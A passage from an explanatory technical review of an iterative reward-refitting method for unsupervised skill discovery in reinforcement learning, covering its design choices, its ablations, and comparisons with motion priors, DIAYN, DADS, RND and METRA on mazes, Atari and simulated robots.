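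Stopping early can help because it smooths the reward. The formula for the best output treats every state separately, which makes sense in the maze, where there are at most 1,024 positions and the refit draws each common one many times. But a robot's observation almost never repeats exactly, so a network with unlimited capacity and training time could output a at every positive sample and −a at every negative one, even when two were nearly identical. The reward would then jump between neighbouring postures, and the agent would learn nothing from it.

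The robots' network cannot do this. With an observation of 100 numbers, it would have about 8,900 weights, too few to memorise hundreds of thousands of samples, and 300 updates leave it little time to fit fine detail. It has to give similar outputs for similar observations, so the shares in the formula become averages over nearby observations. A posture then scores high if most nearby samples are positive.

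Smoothing also helps the agent find the reward. In the corridor, a smooth network would spread some of cell 17's high output to the cells before it, so the reward would rise as the agent approaches. But if a new posture closely resembles one that the policy adopts all the time, smoothing can let the many negatives around it pull its output below zero, and clipping then removes the reward.

### Adversarial motion priors

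The closest widely used relative of this reward is the adversarial motion prior, which comes from computer animation. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *AMP* to make simulated characters carry out tasks while moving like the people in a set of motion recordings. They trained a discriminator, again by least squares, to output 1 for pairs of consecutive states from the recordings and −1 for pairs that the character produced. The recordings serve as the positive samples and the character's own movements as the negatives, with *a* equal to 1.

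Their reward formula is different:

r = max(0, 1 − (D − 1)²/4),

where D is now the discriminator's output and no longer a probability. The reward is 1 when D is 1 and falls to 0 when D is −1. At an undecided output of 0 it is 0.75, whereas clipping to the range 0 to a would give nothing.

The difference comes from the purpose of each method. When a character imitates the recordings perfectly, the discriminator cannot tell the two sets apart and outputs 0 everywhere, so the character should be rewarded for that output. In Meier and Mujika's loop, an output of 0 means that a state is as common among the negatives as among the positives, so there is no reason to send the agent there.

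Many imitation methods use a logistic loss instead of least squares. They label the expert's samples 1 and the agent's 0, and the network outputs an unrestricted number, the logit, which a sigmoid function converts to a probability. If Meier and Mujika's three sets went into such a loss, with the same weights, the best logit would be

ℓ* = log(p₊ / (p₋ + p_all)).

The logit ℓ* is positive exactly when R* is. The two are related by R* = a tanh(ℓ*/2), so the ideal solutions for both losses rank all states in the same order. They differ in scale, because a state found only among the positives has an infinite logit but a least-squares output equal to a.

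The table shows three reward formulas applied to the corridor, with a = 1. The last column uses −log(1 − D), where log is the natural logarithm and D is the probability from the logistic loss.

| Case | Least-squares output | Clipped to 0–1 | Motion-prior reward | Logistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 12 | −0.80 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Cell 13 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
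| Cell 14 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1.64 |
| Cell 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No upper limit |

The motion-prior reward would work badly in the loop because it would rise only from 0.79 to 1 between cell 13 and cell 17, giving an agent little reason to leave the edge of its familiar range. The logistic reward increases steeply towards new states, but it has no upper limit, so the reward for one rare state could outweigh everything else the agent might do. Clipping the least-squares output gives the agent a strong incentive to move on and keeps the reward within a known range.

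Both imitation rewards also give the agent some reward for surviving in fairly familiar states. Peng and colleagues report a failure that fits this pattern. When they trained a humanoid to copy a recording of a front-flip, it tended to shuffle forwards to avoid falling instead of attempting the flip. In most of their tasks, an episode ends when any part of the body except the feet touches the ground, so a character that fails the flip loses all its future reward, while one that shuffles can keep collecting a little at every step. They describe this as a local optimum and do not test whether the shape of the reward caused it.

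Peng and colleagues chose least squares because the sigmoid flattens out when its output is near 0 or 1, which can leave the policy with too little signal to learn from. Mao and colleagues had made the same argument for image generation, where the generator learns directly from the discriminator's gradient. The argument applies only in part to a reinforcement-learning agent, which does not receive that gradient and learns only from differences in reward. If the positive and negative samples are easy to separate, a least-squares discriminator can also output −1 for everything the agent does, and the reward is then zero everywhere.

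Mao and colleagues also tried labelling the images with either −1 and 1 or 0 and 1, and found similar performance. The choice of labels can still matter in reinforcement learning. If Meier and Mujika used targets of 0 and a, the best output would never be negative, so clipping at zero would no longer remove the reward from familiar states. The agent would receive 0.10a per step in cell 12, which is small but enough to give it a reason to stay.

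A motion prior also needs a gradient penalty, which Meier and Mujika do not use. Peng and colleagues add this penalty to the loss to discourage the discriminator's output from changing steeply around the recorded motions. Without it, a small change in the character's movement can produce a large change in reward, and the policy tends to overshoot the motions it should copy. The penalty was the most important component in their ablation experiments. Removing it caused large swings in performance during training and visible flaws in the final movements.

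Meier and Mujika probably need a gradient penalty less because they keep the reward network fixed while a policy trains. In Peng and colleagues' system, the discriminator and the policy change together, so each keeps adjusting to the other. Training a small network briefly also limits how steep the robots' reward can become. Nobody in this literature appears to have tested whether a gradient penalty would improve the loop further.

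The least-squares version has since moved from animation to real robots. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot with the same targets, reward formula and gradient penalty. Their positive samples came from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd. They gave the learned reward a weight of 0.65 and a simple hand-written reward for following speed commands a weight of 0.35. The learned reward replaced 13 hand-written style terms, and the resulting policy followed forward speed commands while using less energy than the policy trained with those terms. In simulation, a policy trained with no style reward moved by vibrating its legs so violently that the researchers did not try it on the robot.

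Recent work on humanoid robots uses both kinds of loss. Zhao and colleagues keep the targets of 1 and −1 and the same reward formula. *SkillX* (Ye, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) also keeps them, and trains a humanoid to play soccer with a separate discriminator for each skill. Without the separate discriminators, success fell from 88.0% to 79.5% on a dribble-and-shoot task and from 81.7% to 79.3% on a longer task. With 1,000 trials per method, the second drop could be chance.

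*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu et al., 2026) uses the logistic loss with labels of 1 and 0. The method adds a small network to a motion prior's discriminator so that its score, D, depends on the current task, and rewards the agent with −log(1 − D). It earned higher returns than the ordinary motion prior on all five simulated tasks. The improvement cannot be attributed to the loss, because the experiment was designed to test the effect of making the score depend on the task, and did not compare the logistic loss with least squares in otherwise identical systems.

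## Training the policy on each new reward

After many rounds, the reward is too far from the starting position for a new agent to find it by chance. An agent acting at random would need about 7 × 10²⁷ episodes on average to reach the far corner of the maze, and one round of training allows about 490,000.

Meier and Mujika get around this by using each policy to help train the next. The new agent starts with the old value network and most of the old policy network, and for much of its training the old policy plays the first part of each episode.

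### Keeping the value network

Two consecutive rewards differ, but they favour neighbouring states, so the old value estimates still point roughly the right way. Suppose that the last policy in the corridor learned to collect the maze's maximum reward of 0.05 at every step in cells 4 to 6. With γ at 0.99, those cells have a value of 5, cell 3 has a value of 4.95 and cell 2 about 4.90. A new round begins, and none of these cells gives any reward now. For an agent in cell 3, the three possible moves give

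- forward to cell 4: δ = 0.99 × 5 − 4.95 = 0
- standing still: δ = 0.99 × 4.95 − 4.95 ≈ −0.05
- back to cell 2: δ = 0.99 × 4.90 − 4.95 ≈ −0.10

Training therefore makes the agent less likely to stand still or go back even before it has received any reward. The penalty for standing still is as large as the biggest reward in the maze.

This help fades, however, because cells 4 to 6 no longer give a reward and each update lowers their estimated value a little. A round in the maze has 60,000 updates. If the agent has not found cells 7 to 9 by the time these estimates reach zero, the value network can no longer guide it.

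Other work also suggests keeping the value network, or critic. In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm on 100 ordered pairs of tasks and measured how much the first task sped up learning of the second. On their scale, 0 means no benefit over learning from scratch and 1 would mean perfect performance from the first step. Carrying over only the critic gave 0.20, using only the old policy to gather the first experience gave 0.09, and carrying over only the actor gave 0.06. All three together gave 0.35, almost exactly their sum. In *ACCRUE* (2026), a study of robots that learn a series of tasks, resetting the critic at each stage made learning less efficient.

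### Resetting the policy's last layer

The new policy network starts as a copy of the old one, but with the weights of its final layer set to zero. This gives all five actions in the maze equal probability and makes a robot's average action zero, with a fixed spread around it. The earlier layers keep what they have learned about the environment, such as features that distinguish one side of a wall from the other.

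Copying the final layer as well would preserve the old behaviour, but a policy at the end of training may choose the same action almost every time. Meier and Mujika observe that this slows down learning on a new reward or stops it completely. The mathematics of the policy update shows why. On average, an update changes the score behind an action in proportion to

π(a) × (how much better a is than the policy's average action).

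Even when an action has become the right one, its score rises 200 times more slowly if the old policy picks it once in a thousand steps than if the policy picks it once in five.

Zeroing the final layer also keeps the first update from changing the earlier layers, because the error signal reaches them only through the final layer's weights. For the robots, Meier and Mujika halve the learning rate in the earlier layers of both the policy and value networks, because they found that this transferred more knowledge.

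They do not report a run that keeps the final layer, so the best evidence on this point comes from Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026). In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, they study loss of plasticity, the tendency of a trained network to become worse at learning new objectives, in PPO policies that draw each action from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Under fairly mild assumptions, they prove that as σ shrinks, the policy's gradient grows at least as fast as 1/σ and the curvature of the training objective grows as 1/σ². A learning rate that worked well earlier can then become too large.

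They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach target positions, locked its base joint, and continued training. Policies whose σ they reset to its initial value solved the changed task within 100 iterations and did much better than policies that kept their shrunken σ. On a real arm, the reset policy had an average score of 0.045 over 50 targets, while the three policies without a reset scored between −0.013 and −0.009. The hardware test used only one trained policy per method, while the simulation used 30. The experiment supports Meier and Mujika's reasoning but doesn't show that their exact method works, because it changed the robot's body instead of its reward, and the reset widened the spread of actions without erasing the average action.

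A closer match for the changing reward is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers train a language model to score well on a reward model fitted to people's preferences. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this cycle four times, with a larger model standing in for the human judges. When each round continued from the last policy, entropy fell, and the average score from the stand-in judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting every round from the original model was the most robust choice, though it gave up the progress of earlier rounds. After a full restart, the maze agent would never find the later rewards. Zeroing one layer is a compromise that erases the agent's habits but keeps its learned features.

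The results of Wołczyk and colleagues favour keeping the actor whole and resetting the critic's output layer, the opposite of what Meier and Mujika do. A new output layer for each task reduced the actor's transfer from 0.12 to 0.06 but raised the critic's from 0.15 to 0.20. Differences in the setting could explain this. Their algorithm, soft actor-critic, rewards randomness throughout training, so an old policy is less likely to have become rigid. Their tasks also involve different objects and goals, which makes old value estimates less reliable than they are for two neighbouring rewards in a maze. When they also transferred the critic and the old policy's exploration, replacing the actor's output layer made little difference, with transfer at 0.35 instead of 0.36.

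Because only the policy's last layer is reset, its other layers and the whole value network train through every round and may lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning. *AltNet* (2025) notes that the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links it partly to growing weights, which make each update smaller relative to the weights. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that methods for preserving plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder of their three control tasks. Resetting more of the network is a common remedy, but in this loop a full reset would also erase the knowledge that makes distant rewards learnable. Meier and Mujika do not measure plasticity, but their Atari agent was still learning new skills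 after a few hundred rounds, so any loss was not severe enough to stop it from learning.

### Letting the old policy start the episode

In a guided episode, the old policy acts for a random number of steps, often bringing the agent close to the new reward, and then the new policy takes over. In the corridor, if the reward is in cells 7 to 9, the new policy might take over in cell 6, and the agent would reach the reward in a few random steps.

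Each maze episode lasts 250 steps. For the first two thirds of training, the old policy guides the start of each episode for a number of steps drawn uniformly between 0 and 200, and then the new policy takes over. For the last third, the new policy plays whole episodes alone. If the old policy always took the first 200 steps, the new one would never practise the beginning of the route and would probably fail once the guiding stopped. With random handovers, the new policy sometimes takes over near the reward, where it quickly learns the value of nearby states. When it takes over further back, it only has to reach a state whose value it has already learned.

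This schedule helps less as the route gets longer. An old policy reaches its reward in about 69% of guided episodes if it needs 62 steps, but in only 25% if it needs 150. Still, guiding has an advantage over copied weights because training cannot overwrite it. Meier and Mujika consider it the most effective of their mechanisms when the reward is sparse and the agent needs many updates to learn it. They don't use it for the robots, whose environments have no distant regions to reach.

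### What happens without each mechanism

To test the mechanisms separately, Meier and Mujika stored the 40 reward networks from one run in the maze and trained agents on them in the order they were created. All agents therefore faced the same tasks, regardless of the samples their own policies would have produced. An agent counted as solving a reward if it found any positive reward, which is a lenient standard. Meier and Mujika repeated each version three times.

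Meier and Mujika ran the complete loop on the robots and measured the result in two ways. One is the best skill's score under the hand-written reward for running forwards. The other is the mutual information between the skill and the robot's speed along one axis, which is high when different skills produce different speeds and the speed is easy to predict from the skill. The ± figures are the spreads they report.

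| Version | Maze: rewards solved, of 40 | Ant: score | Humanoid: score | Ant: mutual information | Humanoid: mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40 in every run | 2,506 ± 511 | 9,092 ± 1,063 | 1.33 ± 0.11 | 1.29 ± 0.25 |
| No policy reuse | 29.3 ± 9.5 | 1,731 ± 634 | 8,906 ± 616 | 1.09 ± 0.16 | 0.88 ± 0.19 |
| No value reuse | 18.7 ± 11.6 | 2,246 ± 794 | 7,357 ± 816 | 1.28 ± 0.15 | 1.01 ± 0.09 |
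| No guiding | 19 ± 8.5 | – | – | – | – |

Three repeats are too few to establish that policy reuse matters least, although the maze averages suggest it. If the spreads are standard deviations, a 95% confidence interval for the average without policy reuse runs from about 6 to beyond 40, and the other two intervals are just as wide. Comparing the full method with a single ablation also gives only weak evidence that the missing mechanism matters. Suppose that all three full runs succeeded and all three runs without guiding failed. If guiding made no difference, randomly assigning the three successes among the six runs would produce that split one time in 20. The three ablations together are stronger evidence, because the same calculation for nine failures and three successes gives one in 220. The maze results are reasonable evidence that the agent needs more than two of the mechanisms, but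 not that one matters more than another. They also come from only one maze and one sequence of rewards.

The robot results, from ten runs each, are more mixed. For the ant, removing policy reuse clearly lowered both measures, while the drop from removing value reuse was small enough to be chance. For the humanoid, only removing value reuse hurt the running score, but removing either one made the skills' speeds less distinct. Removing a mechanism never improved the results, and no robot failed as the maze agents did. A robot without guiding, and with a new policy or value network in each round, can still find its next reward, probably because the new postures and speeds are only a few movements away from where it starts.

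### Entropy as a way to vary the samples

Entropy regularisation also makes the negative samples more varied, which lets each refit move the reward further. Suppose cells 4 to 6 of the corridor all give reward. An agent with almost no randomness may walk to cell 4 and stay there, since it gains nothing by going further. The negatives then contain cell 4 many times but never cells 5 and 6, so those two cells keep their high reward and the next round achieves little. If the agent instead wanders around the rewarded area, the negatives include all three cells and the refit moves the reward beyond them.

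Meier and Mujika tested this by training agents with different entropy coefficients and counting the maze positions they had visited after 60 rounds. Higher coefficients led to faster coverage up to a point, beyond which the policies no longer reached rewards far from the start. More training would not have helped, because the entropy term changes which policy is optimal.

A rough calculation shows how sharp this effect is. If a policy balances return against entropy perfectly, its odds of choosing one action over another are exp(ΔQ/c), where ΔQ is the difference in expected return and c is the entropy coefficient. With a discount factor of 0.99, a goal that gives a reward of 0.05 per step is worth 5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.83 from 100 steps away, and wasting one step reduces that by 1%, or about 0.018. With the two coefficients Meier and Mujika use to illustrate the problem, the odds of stepping towards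 the goal rather than standing still are about 1,500 to 1 at 0.0025 and 1.7 to 1 at 0.035. At 1.7 to 1, the agent would seldom reach the goal, so its expected return would be even lower than 1.83.

Meier and Mujika solve this with adaptive entropy regularisation. The entropy coefficient is 0.005, plus an extra 0.05 in states where the reward is positive. The agent can then walk almost directly to the rewarded area and move about freely there. With this change, the agents visited every position in the maze in all runs. Meier and Mujika also needed it to create the 40 rewards used in the ablation. They use the same scheme for *Montezuma's Revenge*, with a coefficient of 0.003 and an extra 0.03. They don't use it for the robots, because less random policies score better on the measures in the table.

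Entropy can also vary over time instead of from state to state. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, analyse agents whose environment or goal keeps changing. They show that the loss in each period is at most about

C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ,

where ξ is how far the best policy has moved, λ is the entropy coefficient, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the cost of adapting too slowly and the second the cost of needless randomness. The sum is smallest at λ = √(C₁ξ/C₂), so a change four times as large calls for twice as much entropy.

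In the loop, this would mean raising the entropy coefficient after each refit and lowering it as the policy settles. On its own, this schedule would hurt the sampling, because the policy would be least random when the program collects the negatives. It could still be useful for the small coefficient that applies in every state, if the program keeps the extra entropy in rewarded states.

### When to stop training a skill

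The maze agent trains for the same number of steps in every round. *Montezuma's Revenge* runs much more slowly, so Meier and Mujika adjust the length of training to the difficulty of each skill:

1. Train for 1 million steps with guiding. The old policy takes between 0 and 450 of the 500 steps in each episode.
2. Train for another 650,000 steps without guiding.
3. If the average reward falls after the guiding stops, or is too low at any point, return to guiding for 650,000 steps.
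4. If more than 10% of episodes reach a terminal state, keep training.

The minimum score was 5 per 500 steps. The largest reward per step is 0.05, so reaching that score takes 100 steps at full reward, and an agent must get to the rewarded area by step 400 and stay there. This is much stricter than the maze ablation's standard of finding any positive reward.

The strictness matters because the program collects the next round's samples without guiding. A policy that succeeds only with its predecessor's help would start its random steps in the wrong place.

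### The cost of relearning

Even with all three mechanisms, most of the computation goes into training the policies, and Meier and Mujika list this relearning as one of the method's main limitations. Each round in the maze takes about 123 million steps, so learning 40 skills takes nearly 5 billion. Their simulator runs more than a million steps per second on one graphics card, so all 40 skills take little over an hour. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, an experiment can run for several days before the agent enters a new room.

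One suggestion is to relabel old experience by storing earlier runs and scoring them again with the new reward network, which needs only the observations. The agent could then learn how to reach a newly rewarded state from an old run that passed through it. But A2C and PPO learn from the current policy's own actions, so this would probably require a different learning algorithm.

Their other suggestion is meta-learning, which trains a system to learn new tasks quickly. The follow-up that Shabbar proposes uses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights θ that minimise

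E_τ [ L_τ(U_τ(θ)) ].

Here τ is a task, U_τ(θ) denotes the weights after some training on that task, and L_τ is the loss that remains. The starting weights need not perform well on any task, as long as they do after a little training. In the loop, each reward network would define one task. Meier and Mujika copy the weights from an agent trained only to do well on the previous reward, not to learn the next one easily.

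The in-progress proposal is about a page long and reports no experiments. It also doesn't resolve a mismatch with MAML, which assumes that the program can draw tasks freely from a distribution, whereas the loop creates its rewards one at a time, each beyond the last. Starting weights that adapt quickly to the first 20 rewards may not adapt quickly to the 21st, and training on old rewards would use up some of the computation that the technique is meant to save.

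## What the experiments found

Meier and Mujika tested the loop in the maze, in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and on three simulated robots. The maze and game tests measure how far the agent can get from its starting position. The robot tests check whether any learned skill does well at a task whose reward the agent never trained on.

### The maze

The agent starts in the top left corner, and the bottom right corner is the hardest place to reach. Meier and Mujika used dynamic programming to calculate that a random walk would need 7 × 10²⁷ episodes on average to get there. Their loop needed roughly 40 rounds, or about 20 million episodes.

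The comparison shows that random movement alone does not solve the maze, but a random walk is a weak baseline. The maze is small enough to count the agent's visits to each position and reward it for going to those with low counts, an approach researchers had used for years. Meier and Mujika did not compare the loop with this or any other exploration or skill-discovery method in the maze, so the result does not show that the loop explores better than the alternatives.

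In a T-shaped maze, the loop followed one arm to the end, then backtracked and explored the other, as the archive should make possible. However, it failed in a maze with one-way traps.

### *Montezuma's Revenge*

In the first room of the game, the agent has to collect a key and open one of two doors, and it loses a life if it touches a skull or falls too far. The first skills only keep the agent near its starting position. By the end of training, after a few hundred skills, the agent collects the key, opens a door, avoids several enemies and visits four rooms. It does this from the screen image alone, with the life counter cropped out, and never receives the game's score.

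The 29th skill shows how specific the learned reward can become. The agent earns a reward for standing on the ladder only once the skull is dead, even though it has to use the ladder to kill the skull. The choice of samples can explain this, because earlier policies often climbed the ladder with the skull still in the room. The negative samples therefore contain many such images, while images of the ladder without the skull were still new.

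The game experiment is more a demonstration than a benchmark, because Meier and Mujika report no game score, number of runs or comparison with another method. They claim that the skills perform at a level that takes ordinary reinforcement learning millions of steps, but their loop also needs at least 1.65 million steps per skill, or about 500 million for 300 skills. They acknowledge that methods that reward an agent for novelty had already done very well in hard Atari games, though those methods normally produce one policy rather than a collection of skills.

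### The best of 50 robot skills

The robots are simulated in Brax, a fast physics engine. The half-cheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, the ant has four legs, and the humanoid is the hardest of the three to control. Each comes with a hand-written reward for running forwards.

The half-cheetah learned front-flips and back-flips, and the ant and the humanoid learned to run in many directions. In one skill, the humanoid hops forwards on one leg. Meier and Mujika selected these examples because they were interesting, so they are weak evidence of what a typical skill looks like.

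For a numerical test, they took the skill, out of 50, that scored highest on the hand-written reward and measured how many steps PPO needs to reach the same score when it trains on that reward from scratch. Both figures are averages over ten runs. The last column gives the policy-training steps for all 50 skills.

| Robot | Score of the best skill | PPO steps to match it | Steps to train 50 skills |
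|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 1,094 ± 1,130 | 340,000 ± 50,000 | 500 million |
| Ant | 2,506 ± 511 | 1.2 million ± 0.24 million | 500 million |
| Humanoid | 9,092 ± 1,063 | 55 million ± 27 million | 1 billion |

The half-cheetah's spread is larger than its average, so the quality of its best skill varied greatly between runs. In the main result, Meier and Mujika claim that their humanoid agent learned to run as fast as a supervised agent trained for tens of millions of steps. The claim is accurate, but a reader could easily misread it as saying that the loop saved those steps.

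For the humanoid, the loop used about 18 times as many steps as the agent that trained from scratch. The ratio was about 420 for the ant and 1,470 for the half-cheetah. Collecting samples added another 139 million steps in each case, which raised the humanoid's ratio to 21. Even a single ant skill, learned in one round, took eight times as many steps as learning to run that well from scratch. The humanoid loop passed 55 million steps during its third round.

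The figure of 55 million is too low. Three of the ten humanoid runs had not matched the score after 100 million steps, so Meier and Mujika stopped them and counted each as 100 million. The other seven must therefore have averaged about 36 million. The comparison still fails after this correction, because the three unfinished runs would have needed more than 3 billion steps each to bring the average up to 1 billion. The stated spread of ± 27 million is probably not a standard deviation, which would have to be at least 29 million with three values at 100 million and a mean of 55 million.

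The PPO baseline was strong. For a fixed number of training steps, Meier and Mujika searched over 200 runs for the settings that gave the highest final score. They increased the number of steps until the best run beat the skill, then trained the ten agents with that run's settings. An untuned agent would probably have taken longer. The table leaves out both this search and the one for the loop's own PPO settings, which took 4 billion steps for the humanoid.

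### What the robot scores show about reuse

The loop reduces the number of steps that need a task reward. Running one full episode for each of 50 skills takes at most 50,000 steps, about a thousandth of the 55 million that PPO needed on the humanoid. This would matter if a person supplied the reward, because someone could watch 50 clips and pick the best runner but could not score every step of PPO's training by hand.

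The saving requires the library of skills to exist already, so the library's value depends on how many tasks it can serve. If every task were as hard as running is for the humanoid, the savings would make up for building the library after about 18 tasks, or 21 with the sampling included. For the ant, this would take more than 400 tasks. Only 50 skills are available, so most of those tasks would have to share a skill.

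Meier and Mujika tested only one task per robot, running forwards. This task is a favourable choice because the robots observe their speed but not their location, and the PPO settings were tuned for running forwards. A library that contains a fast runner may not contain a policy for turning on the spot or carrying a load. The score of 9,092 averages the best skill from each of the ten runs and doesn't measure the other 490 skills.

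The experiment shows that the loop can produce a ready-made solution to one task without training on that task's reward, but not that doing so takes fewer resources overall. The researchers did not use a skill as the starting point for further training, so the experiment also does not show that the skills speed up later learning.

### Measuring how different the skills are

The second test measures the mutual information between the skill and the robot's speed along one axis, which is

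I(V; Z) = H(V) − H(V | Z),

where V is the speed, Z is the skill and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the speed when the skill is unknown, and the second is what remains once the skill is known. If one skill always runs forwards at 3 metres per second and another always runs backwards at the same speed, knowing the skill settles the matter, and the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. If both skills produce the same mixture of speeds, it is zero.

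Meier and Mujika divide speeds between −10 and 10 into 1,000 bins and count how often each skill falls into each bin. They use only the second half of each run, because every skill starts from the same position. The comparison includes four methods that see the full observation:

- DIAYN rewards skills that a discriminator can recognise.
- DADS rewards skills whose effects are predictable when the skill is known but differ from one skill to another.
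- Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network, and rewards the agent for states where the copy is still poor, which tend to be new.
- Disagreement trains several networks to predict what happens next and rewards the agent where their predictions differ.

RND and Disagreement each produce only one policy, so Meier and Mujika saved copies of it during training and treated each copy as a skill, an idea they credit to two reviewers. The table also includes versions of DIAYN and a goal-reaching method that use only the robot's horizontal velocity. Restricting them this way requires a person to know which features matter.

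| Method | Input | Half-cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meier and Mujika | Full observation | 1.40 ± 0.21 | 1.33 ± 0.11 | 1.29 ± 0.25 |
| DIAYN | Full observation | 0.49 ± 0.16 | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.07 ± 0.01 |
| DADS | Full observation | – | 0.32 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |
| RND | Full observation | – | 0.26 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.17 |
| Disagreement | Full observation | – | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.05 ± 0.14 |
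| DIAYN | Velocity only | 1.82 ± 0.20 | 1.12 ± 0.27 | 0.93 ± 0.13 |
| Goal-reaching | Velocity only | 1.63 ± 0.16 | 1.22 ± 0.19 | 0.77 ± 0.15 |

If these figures use natural logarithms, a value of 1.40 corresponds to about four perfectly distinct speeds, and 0.07 means the skills are almost impossible to tell apart by speed. Among methods that use the full observation, the loop has the highest value on every robot. It also beats the velocity-only methods on the humanoid. Its lead over the goal-reaching method on the ant is small enough to be due to chance.

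On the half-cheetah, both velocity-only methods score higher than the loop, and DIAYN's lead of 0.42 is too large to dismiss. Meier and Mujika list as one of their contributions that their method outscores methods that explicitly optimise this measure. This is true for two of the three robots, or for all three if the other methods are not allowed to use hand-picked features.

Disagreement trained a better humanoid runner than the loop did, scoring 10,107 ± 736 under the hand-written reward against the loop's 9,092. If both averages come from ten runs and the spreads are standard deviations, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. RND scored 7,734 ± 1,916. On the ant, however, both RND and Disagreement failed, scoring 9 and −170, while the loop scored 2,506.

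Meier and Mujika point out that they had tuned RND and Disagreement to maximise the mutual information between skill and speed, which encourages running. They used 100 runs of 200 million steps for each method and robot. The loop's settings also came from a search that rewarded running forwards, so the tuning favoured running in all three methods.

They explain the difference between the robots by arguing that an ant can visit a huge variety of states without moving in any useful way, whereas a humanoid falls over unless its policy is fairly specific. This is plausible, but they don't test it. The results do show that a reward for novelty can be enough to produce fast running on one robot but useless on another.

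### Why DIAYN and DADS scored so low

Meier and Mujika attribute this result to a shortcut they had criticised in DIAYN, which is to learn skills that differ in only a few dimensions of the observation. The table supports their explanation. Restricting DIAYN to velocity blocks the shortcut, and its value on the ant rises from 0.07 to 1.12.

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, describe another problem, which arises when a robot arm receives a diversity reward on top of a rare reward for success. The diversity reward is

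r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the agent is running skill z, given state s, and p(z) is the probability of choosing that skill in the first place. Suppose there are ten equally likely skills. In a familiar state, the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, so the reward is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. In a state unlike any in its training data, it may do no better than guess, and the reward falls to log(0.1/0.1) = 0. An agent that tries something new therefore loses 2.2 per step, and learns to stay where the discriminator already recognises it.

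DIAYN has the same incentive but no task reward to offset it. The loop reverses this incentive, because clipping leaves familiar states with zero reward and the states just beyond them earn the most. This probably explains part of the difference in results, although Yang and colleagues did not study these robots. The penalty also depends on how the discriminator generalises. If a new state resembles those the skill usually visits, the discriminator may still identify the skill confidently, and the agent then incurs no penalty.

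Mutual information can also fail to reward wider exploration, even when it is estimated perfectly. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) compares two sets of four skills in a grid. In the first set, each skill stays in one cell of its own. In the second, each skill divides its time equally between two cells of its own. The second set covers twice as many cells, but its mutual information is log 8 − log 2 = log 4, the same as for the first.

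A maze experiment shows the same pattern. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, ran DIAYN and DADS for 250,000 steps. Both methods produced skills with clearly distinguishable paths, but none of the skills reached the right-hand side of the maze.

Mutual information has the same weakness as a metric. Two robots running at perfectly steady speeds in neighbouring bins, only 0.02 apart, would count as fully distinct, just as if one ran forwards and the other backwards. The table therefore shows that the loop's skills control speed well, but not how wide a range of speeds they cover. Meier and Mujika plot the speeds of the early skills, which spread in many directions for both the ant and the humanoid.

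### Skill discovery since 2022

The best-known response to this weakness is METRA, which Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, built around distance. A network φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, and a skill z is a direction in that space. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

with the constraint that φ may change by at most 1 between states one step apart. In the corridor example, φ could simply be the cell number. A skill that points forwards then earns 1 for each new cell, and over an episode the rewards add up to the distance it has covered. Two skills that stop in cells 0 and 1 are as distinguishable as two that stop in cells 0 and 30, but METRA gives much more reward to the second pair.

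Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five environments. METRA was the only one that discovered varied ways for a four-legged robot and a humanoid to move around when they saw only camera images. The loop had handled images in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but its robots received joint positions and speeds as numbers. As in the 2022 result, RND and Disagreement failed to explore an ant's surroundings fully. Park and colleagues think this happened because such an agent can keep finding new joint angles without going anywhere.

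In a more thorough test of reuse, they froze the learned skills and trained a second policy to choose among them. METRA had the best or nearly the best results on all five tasks. If the task is to reach a particular state, METRA can calculate a suitable skill using the direction from φ of the current state to φ of the goal, which avoids trying 50 skills and scoring them with the true reward.

METRA's advantage varies with the environment. Le Tolguenec and colleagues gave six skills to each skill-based method and measured how much of the environment the agent covered, relative to the best run of any method. Their method, LEADS, combines diversity with a preference for rarely visited states. In the hardest maze it scored 91%, compared with 55% for METRA, 44% for DIAYN and 31% for RND. In a task where a robot arm slides a puck, METRA (51%) did no better than DIAYN (52%).

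Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, identify two other problems with METRA. It reuses stored experience labelled by skill, but the meaning of each skill changes as φ changes, so old labels become misleading. Its policies can also depend on absolute position, so the same skill may follow a different path if the robot starts elsewhere. Their method, GenDa, relabels old experience and hides most information about absolute position from the policy. It achieved the best coverage in every environment tested, and learned useful skills for a simulated dog and fish where the other methods failed.

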